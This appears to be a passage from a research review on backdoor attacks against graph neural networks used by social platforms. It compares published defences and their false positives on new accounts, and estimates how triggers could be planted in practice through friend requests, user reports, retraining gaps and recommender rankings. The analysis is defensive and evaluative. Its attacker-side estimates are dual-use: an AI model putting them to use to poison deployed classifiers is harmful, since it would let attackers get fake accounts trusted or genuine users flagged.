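RIGBD appears in all four papers, so its results show how far the tests agree. The table gives ASR under DPGBA, in per cent.

| Test | RIGBD on Cora | RIGBD on ogbn-arxiv | Paper's own defence on Cora | Paper's own defence on ogbn-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 0.01 | 0.00 | – | – |
| *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* | 12.40 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.06 |
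| *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* | 0.00 | 4.02 | 0.87 | 0.00 |
| *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* | 75.48 | 61.48 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

The 0.00 for RIGBD on Cora in the third row does not show a successful defence, because clean accuracy in that test was 1.85%, far below what random guessing among seven classes would give. RIGBD flagged about 55 nodes for every poisoned one, so retraining presumably pushed the model away from the correct labels for almost all nodes.

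*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* attributes RIGBD's failures to sensitivity to the attack's strength, since its own test on Cora used 10 poisoned nodes instead of 40. That can't be the whole explanation, because Zhang and colleagues also tried 10 poisoned nodes on Cora and got an ASR of 0.05%, and both papers used 565 on ogbn-arxiv. The number of links may matter more on ogbn-arxiv, where DPGBA joined each target to all three planted nodes in the later test. Random dropping removes all three links in one round out of eight, compared with one in two for a single link.

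Three groups therefore got worse results from RIGBD than its original paper reports. SimGuard, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD have had fewer outside tests, so their near-zero ASRs deserve similar caution.

### Errors on genuine newcomers

A detector may mistake a genuine new account for a poisoned node if the account joined shortly before training and is therefore in the training graph. If it joined later, only a filter on new nodes can flag it, but its classification still depends on a model that earlier detection mistakes may have distorted.

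A node with few links should appear unstable under RIGBD, because losing one neighbour out of three changes the average over its neighbours more than losing one out of 99. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing the average scores of clean nodes with one, two or three links against those of poisoned nodes.

| Dataset | One link | Two links | Three links | Poisoned nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
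| Cora | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 12.70 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.67 | 10.67 |
| Wisconsin | 0.64 | 1.94 | 1.48 | 6.08 |
| Texas | 0.65 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 4.10 |

The gap is wide on Cora and ogbn-arxiv but narrower on Wisconsin and Texas, two small graphs in which linked nodes tend to differ. These figures are averages, so they don't show what share of genuine nodes is above the cut-off.

Nodes with one link score lowest because RIGBD restores a node's links whenever it loses all of them, so a single link is never lost. RIGBD therefore also misses a poisoned account whose only link is to the planted node, since the trigger never disappears and the account looks stable. With $n$ genuine friends and one trigger link, the trigger is missing in a share $\beta(1-\beta^n)$ of rounds, which is 44% for three friends, 25% for one and zero for none.

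RIGBD's rule for choosing suspects could wrongly flag more nodes on a platform than on a benchmark. It stops at the first two nodes in a row that don't have the top node's label. With 40 equally common labels and no attack, it stops after flagging about one node. But if 95% of labelled accounts are "trusted", the top account is one of them, and labels fall in random order down the ranking, RIGBD would flag about 420 accounts on average, nearly all of them genuine. PRAETORIAN needs three in a row to stop, so once started it would go through about 8,400. The highest scores in an unattacked graph probably belong to accounts with few or mixed links, which would put new accounts near the top of RIGBD's list.

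*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* is the most explicit about false positives. On graphs with no attack, PRAETORIAN flagged no nodes on Cora or Flickr, 0.011% on Pubmed and 0.002% on ogbn-arxiv. Its analysis by node type covers well-connected nodes, minority classes and unusual communities, but not nodes with few links. The smallest class on Pubmed still has 20.8% of the nodes, so the test doesn't show what happens when 95% of labels are the same.

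The main results for CoGBD include the share of poisoned nodes it finds but not the share of flagged nodes that are clean. Its fixed threshold of 3% implies that it flags about 4,060 of the roughly 135,500 training nodes in ogbn-arxiv. SPEAR poisons 565, so at least 86% of the flagged nodes are clean. Under GTA, which also adds planted nodes, at least 45% are. Giving less suspicious nodes lighter weights limits the damage. Without these weights, clean accuracy under GTA was 60.51% instead of 65.08%. Whether new nodes are affected disproportionately depends on how the code combines neighbours' features. The printed formula sums them, which would produce the largest errors for well-connected nodes, while an average would be noisier for nodes with few neighbours.

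SimGuard poses the most direct risk to genuine new accounts, because it is the only one of the four defences that checks accounts when they join. Its first step marks groups of ten or more nodes with nearly the same features and the same number of links. Planted nodes fit this description, but so do new accounts with default profiles and one friend each. On VK, whose model uses only three profile features, many genuine accounts would match exactly.

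The published tests don't cover this case. *Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* reports the share of flagged nodes that were really triggers, which was at least 99.6% among new nodes in nearly every test, but it gives no false-positive rate for a graph without an attack. Half of the new nodes in its tests carried triggers, so almost any detector would have had plenty to find. Under DPGBA on Pubmed, 99.6% means that about eight of 3,943 genuine nodes were wrongly flagged, or 0.2%. At that rate, a platform with a million genuine sign-ups a day would wrongly remove about 2,000 of them, even on days without an attack.

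## How far benchmark results carry over to a live network

UGBA achieved a 96.59% success rate on ogbn-arxiv, a citation network. Dai and colleagues picked the test nodes at random, assigned the false labels themselves and attached a trigger to every target. On a social network, new accounts differ from old ones, moderators influence the labels, and people can ignore the friend request that would attach a trigger. Most of these differences make a backdoor harder to plant, but a few help the attacker.

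### Random nodes and new nodes

Networks change over time, and a random split hides the change. In *GraphLand*, Bazhenov, Platonov and Prokhorenkova (2024) measured the effect of this change on industrial datasets. They ran two transductive tests of each GNN, one on a random quarter of the nodes and one on the newest quarter. A third, inductive test left the newest nodes out of the training graph.

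The table shows GraphSAGE's scores in per cent. The first row is accuracy, and the others are average precision, which measures how well the model ranks positive cases above the rest.

| Task | Random nodes | Newest nodes | Newest nodes, absent from training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home region of users of the social network Pokec | 40.8 | 16.6 | 8.0 |
| Users who post explicit images on an art network | 48.5 | 40.5 | 40.5 |
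| Fraudulent websites | 20.5 | 16.0 | 13.9 |
| Banned workers on a crowdsourcing platform | 58.4 | 17.1 | 30.9 |

The losses on Pokec are very large. Always guessing the most common region would score 3.0% on the newest users, and GraphSAGE scored only five points higher when it hadn't trained on those users. On the art network, leaving the newest users out of training did not lower the score.

Results on the two fraud tasks are harder to interpret. A constant guess has an average precision equal to the share of positives, and for websites that share fell from 0.66% among random nodes to 0.15% among the newest. Relative to guessing, GraphSAGE did better on the newest sites than on random ones. On the crowdsourcing platform, its scores on the newest workers varied by 8 to 9 points between runs, so the apparent improvement in the last column means little.

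Most backdoor papers choose their test nodes at random and leave them out of training. Bazhenov and colleagues call this unrealistic, because new nodes in real applications almost always appear as the network grows. Their results suggest that published clean accuracies are too optimistic for a live network, but don't show how the attack success rate would change.

Backdoor attacks could succeed more or less often on new accounts that differ from the training data. UGBA's generator designs each trigger from the target's own features, so it may do worse on features unlike those it trained on. But if the model can barely classify new accounts from genuine evidence, a trigger has less evidence to outweigh. This would be easy to test, since ogbn-arxiv comes with a split by publication year.

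The industrial graphs also differ from citation networks in how many links their nodes have. The median node in both the art network and the web graph has two links, which helps the attacker because half the nodes have almost no other neighbours to dilute the influence of a planted one.

On a live network, node features probably help the defender. Features in the usual benchmarks come from text, and UGBA's generator can give a planted node any feature values. In *GraphLand*'s dataset from a review service, a user's features include their browser and the share of their reviews that are negative. An attacker can't write these values directly into the graph. The planted account has to behave in a way that produces them, and the platform may compute them from records the attacker can't see. ABARC, the feature attack by Dong and colleagues, constrains values to the range of real data, but a value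 in that range can still be hard to produce.

### Who decides the labels

Dai and colleagues' case for false labels depends on user reports, and some evidence suggests that reports matter. In 2011, researchers at the University of British Columbia ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. Facebook's defences blocked only 20% of them, and in *The Socialbot Network*, Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues attribute even those blocks to users who had flagged the accounts as spam. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* still separates fake accounts the company found first from those users reported first.

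However, a report that leads to a block isn't necessarily a training label. Facebook might train on reports directly, on reviewers' decisions or on some mixture, and it isn't clear from either source which. Reports also can't get a fake account labelled "genuine", though enough of them might get a genuine account labelled "fake". They therefore wouldn't help the attacker in the running example, who wants the label "trusted". That attacker would have to get fake accounts past a reviewer or use a clean-label attack.

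Platforms make mistakes that could end up as labels. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement on Facebook at about 91%, which implies roughly one action in eleven was wrong. The figure covers all kinds of violations, so the rate for fake accounts may be quite different. Random mistakes don't create a backdoor, because the affected accounts share no trigger, but they could help to hide one. UGBA's false labels on ogbn-arxiv equal about 1% of the genuine labels, and an auditor would have trouble picking them out among a much larger number of accidental errors.

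### Getting a friend request accepted

In the benchmark experiments, the researchers add a link between a planted node and a target by editing a file, but on Facebook an attacker can add that link only if the other person accepts a friend request.

The Vancouver experiment measured how often people accept requests from bots. In the first phase, random users accepted 976 of 5,053 requests, or 19%, according to Route Fifty's *'Socialbot' fools Facebook, and users give up their info* (2011). They accepted 22.3% of requests from bots with female profiles and 15.9% from bots with male ones. Over the full eight weeks, people accepted 3,055 of 8,570 requests, as Adweek's *Beware* reports. Subtracting the first phase leaves 2,079 acceptances from 3,517 requests, or 59%.

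The later requests were accepted more often because people are more willing to accept a stranger who shares friends with them. Boshmaf and colleagues report a success rate of up to 80%, and say they would expect most successful requests to be accepted within three days.

These acceptance rates limit how often the attack can succeed, and ASR doesn't reflect that limit because it counts only targets that already carry the trigger. If 19% of targets accept a stranger's request and the trigger works on 97% of those, the attack succeeds on about 18% of all targets. At an acceptance rate of 59%, it succeeds on about 57%. An attacker could send the same person requests from more fake accounts, but someone who has turned down one stranger will probably turn down others.

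The figures are also fifteen years old. The Register (2011) reported Facebook's reply that it used classifiers for friend requests and fake accounts and limited how fast any account could act. Its defences have presumably improved since, and users may have become more careful or more used to strangers. The 2011 rates show that users' consent was a weak barrier then, but they are a poor guide to any particular platform today.

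Current removal figures are easier to find than current acceptance rates. Meta (2026) says it acted against 692 million fake accounts on Facebook in the third quarter of 2025 and 1.1 billion in the fourth. It often detects fake accounts within minutes of their creation, and its totals exclude the millions of attempts it blocks at sign-up every day. Even so, it estimates that fake accounts made up about 5% of Facebook's daily active people in the fourth quarter. A planted account would therefore face a serious filter, but many fake accounts evidently get through. Because a careless spammer who opens a million accounts adds a million to the count, the totals don't measure how well the filter handles a patient attacker.

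### How many labelled accounts an attacker could reach

The same figures allow a rough estimate for the poisoning stage. In a clean-label attack, the planted accounts have to befriend people already labelled "genuine". Facebook's training labels covered less than 2% of accounts, so if labelled people were as likely as anyone else to accept, the bots' 3,055 friendships would have reached at most about 60 of them.

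Sixty poisoned nodes would be a reasonable number for a benchmark attack. UGBA used 40 on Pubmed and 160 on ogbn-arxiv, although with false labels, which are more effective. The 160 nodes were about 1% of the labels in ogbn-arxiv. But a network of two billion accounts could have up to 40 million labels, in which case 60 poisoned nodes would be about 1.5 per million.

The number of accounts an attacker must poison therefore depends on whether a backdoor requires a fixed number of examples or a fixed share of the labels. If a fixed number is enough to teach the model a trigger, a small group could plant a backdoor in a very large network. If the attacker needs 1% of the labels, they would have to poison 400,000 accounts. At the bots' average of 30 friends each, it would take more than 600,000 bots to reach that many labelled people. The benchmarks can't show which is true, since the largest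 graph in UGBA's tests has 169,343 nodes.

Facebook's engineers think an attack on their classifier would be too large to miss. The second case supports that view, but the first would undermine it.

### Attacking with one's own account or a stranger's

The difficulty also depends on whose account carries the trigger. An attacker who wants their own fake account labelled "trusted" controls both of the accounts being linked, so nobody else has to agree. The Vancouver bots began by befriending one another to look like real people with real friends, and Boshmaf and colleagues found no sign that Facebook noticed the organised campaign. A new account also has few genuine friends to dilute the trigger's effect.

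Any competent detector would normally classify a new account as fake if its only friends are other new accounts, so the backdoor has to outweigh all the genuine evidence against the account. The planted friends must also stay on the network long enough for the model to use them.

An attacker who targets a stranger more likely wants the opposite label, such as getting a rival's genuine account marked "fake". User reports are suited to planting that label, but the rival has to accept a friend request before the trigger can be attached, and the rival's genuine friends dilute it. The usual benchmark test supplies the false labels and attaches the triggers for the attacker.

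Consent matters only where links are mutual, though. On a network like Twitter, anyone can follow a public account, so a planted account can create a link on its own. That link can affect the target only if the GNN passes messages from followers to the accounts they follow. Two other *GraphLand* datasets link people who never dealt with each other. One links users who often review the same businesses, and the other links workers who did the same task. In such graphs, an account can gain a neighbour without its owner knowing.

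### What the production pipeline changes

In the published tests, the GNN classifies a target node using a neighbourhood that contains the trigger. A production system also uses sampling, stored representations and other models. The effects below are inferences from how these systems work.

Neighbour sampling protects popular accounts more than new ones. Utushkin and colleagues sample 30 neighbours at each step in VK's friend recommender, and the average VK user has about 144 friends. One planted friend would be in about a fifth of the samples for an average user, but in every sample for a newcomer with three friends. VK's GNN also uses attention, so if poisoning trained it to give the trigger a large weight, genuine friends would dilute the trigger less than they would in a plain average.

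Delayed refreshes help against short-lived accounts. If a platform recomputes representations once a day and removes most fake accounts within minutes, most planted friends will be gone before the GNN runs. But if one is still there at the refresh, its effect stays in the stored representation until the next refresh, even if moderators delete the account an hour later. LinkedIn's near-line jobs run soon after each event, which shortens both the delay before a planted friend takes effect and the time its effect lasts after the account is deleted.

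ID embeddings probably make UGBA's kind of trigger harder to use. UGBA relies on the features of newly planted nodes, but VK's model has only three features per user, and a new account has no trained ID. However, a model with trained IDs can learn about a particular account, so a planted account that was present during training could itself become the trigger. UGBA's tests did not cover this kind of trigger, because their GCN, GraphSAGE and GAT models had no IDs as inputs.

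LinkedIn's artificial links would dilute the influence of a planted neighbour, as in the earlier calculation. But they also form without anyone having to accept them. The algorithm chooses neighbours by comparing content, and members write their own profiles, so an attacker could try to tailor a profile to be chosen. A throwaway account wouldn't qualify, however, because the algorithm links poorly connected members only to the best-connected tenth.

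A platform also rarely acts on a GNN's output alone. At VK, a separate ranking model uses the GNN's score as one of its inputs, and Facebook's graph-based system is one of several filters, so a trigger that flips the GNN's prediction may leave the final decision unchanged.

### Changing graphs and retraining

A backdoor in a live system also has to survive updates to the model. Evidence from outside graph learning suggests that ordinary backdoors fade with further training. *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models* (2022) studied models that are periodically fine-tuned as the data change, and used the results to design updates that make backdoors fade faster. *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning* (2024) tried three well-known attacks on an image classifier that learned one task after another, and found that large weight changes during later tasks erased the trigger's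 effect.

The closest graph experiment is *BadGCL*. When the model had to choose among all the classes, most older attacks had almost no effect by the end. In an easier version of the test, the model is given each node's task and chooses only between that task's two labels. UGBA finished that version with an ASR of 53% to 60% on CoraFull and Reddit, but this is weak evidence that the backdoor survived, because a model that retained nothing from the first task could score about 50% by chance.

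BadGCL's own trigger finished at 97% or more in the same test. Li and colleagues explain this by comparing two losses on the first task. One, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}$, is the model's loss on clean nodes, and the other, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}$, is its loss on triggered nodes when the target class counts as correct. Call the gap between them $\Phi$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta_t) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}}(\theta_t) + \Phi(\theta_t).$$

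A technique that prevents forgetting keeps the first term on the right low. The attacker designs the trigger to make $\Phi$ small at the start and slow to grow. If both stay low, the backdoor loss also stays low and the trigger still works. Li and colleagues prove an upper limit on this loss that rises with the total change in the weights since the attack.

The proof doesn't help the attacker when a platform retrains from scratch, as VK does, because the backdoor then persists only if the poisoned data remain in the training set.

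VK trains on the last three years of interactions, so poisoned examples could stay in the training data for years unless someone removed them. Deleting a planted account before the next retraining would take its links out of the graph, and the model couldn't learn a trigger from them. Frequent retraining therefore helps against backdoors only to the extent that the platform removes poisoned data in between. Bazhenov and colleagues recommend frequent retraining for a different reason, which is to keep up with a changing network.

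*Dyn-Backdoor* (Chen, Xiong and colleagues, 2021) instead builds its trigger from changes over time. It attacks models that use a series of snapshots of a graph to predict which links will exist next. The trigger is a small pattern of links spread over several snapshots, and it makes the model predict that a chosen link will appear or disappear. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against five models on four datasets, so a changing graph does not by itself prevent backdoors. However, every snapshot contains the same nodes, so no new nodes join the graph, and the attacker can use gradient information from the model during training.

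### From labels to rankings

Most of the deployed systems described earlier rank friends, posts or products. A high ASR in node classification doesn't translate directly into a high position in a ranking.

VK's model shows why. It scores a candidate $v$ for a user $u$ by multiplying two vectors,

$$s(u, v) = \mathbf{z}_u \cdot \mathbf{z}_v .$$

Suppose a trigger attached to the candidate shifts $\mathbf{z}_v$ by $\boldsymbol{\delta}$. The score changes by $\mathbf{z}_u \cdot \boldsymbol{\delta}$, which varies by user. If two users' vectors point in opposite directions, a shift that raises the candidate's score for one lowers it for the other. Instead of moving a node towards one class, as in classification, the attacker has to choose which users to target, and the candidate must outrank its competitors for each of them.

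In *Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) used data from Gowalla, Yelp, MovieLens and Amazon's bookshop to test a backdoor attack. The trigger was a single fake user linked to the 20 items they wanted to promote to a group of target users. With the trigger in place, at least 99% of the target users had promoted items among their top ten recommendations, and these items filled 71% to 92% of the ten places on average. An older method, which adds fake users equal to 10% of the number of real ones, got promoted items into the top ten for 81% to 87% of the target users.

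Recommendations in general got worse by more than 5% on two of the four datasets, although the paper gives 5% as the maximum. On Amazon, the hit rate for the top 20 fell from 0.2013 without an attack to 0.1709 with the trigger active, a relative loss of 15%. The loss was 6% on Gowalla and below 5% on the other two datasets.

The bigger reservation is that the attack assumes control of the platform's training, because it trains its trigger generator and the recommender together with one combined loss. UGBA's attacker only changes the data. The attack also uses a small neural network to produce the fake user's internal representation directly, whereas a real recommender would compute it from what the user did. The target users and items take part in training, so the result is weak evidence about new ones.

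Other experiments support the same conclusion but don't remove these doubts. *Effective backdoor attack on graph neural networks in link prediction tasks* (2024) also uses a single node as its trigger, to change whether a GNN predicts a link between two other nodes. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* (2023) attacks a GNN recommender that many participants train jointly, so that it suggests items a user would normally give the lowest rating. The attacker is one of the participants, which is realistic in that kind of system, but a company that trains its own model has no such participants.

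Two of the obstacles to attacking a classifier are much lower for a recommender. An attacker can link a fake account to a product by buying or rating it, without anyone's approval. The fake account can also produce training labels, because VK's model learns from whether users accept or ignore its suggestions, not from labels assigned by a moderator. The amount of data makes an attack harder, though. VK trains on 1.4 billion such interactions, so an attacker would need 14 million to poison 1% of them.

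### Evidence of real incidents

These experiments show what a backdoor could do under stated conditions, but none of them found one in a deployed GNN. *Turning Privacy-preserving Mechanisms against Federated Learning* includes a test on what it calls a real-life recommender, but the researchers built that system themselves. The Vancouver bots ran on a live network, but that experiment measured infiltration and data collection and did not try to poison a model.

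The operators' papers don't describe an incident either, but they cover accuracy, cost and growth, so they wouldn't be expected to. Meta's reports count fake accounts but don't list the purpose of each one. A company that found a backdoor might prefer to fix it without disclosing it, and a company that missed one would have nothing to report, since its accuracy on ordinary accounts would look normal.
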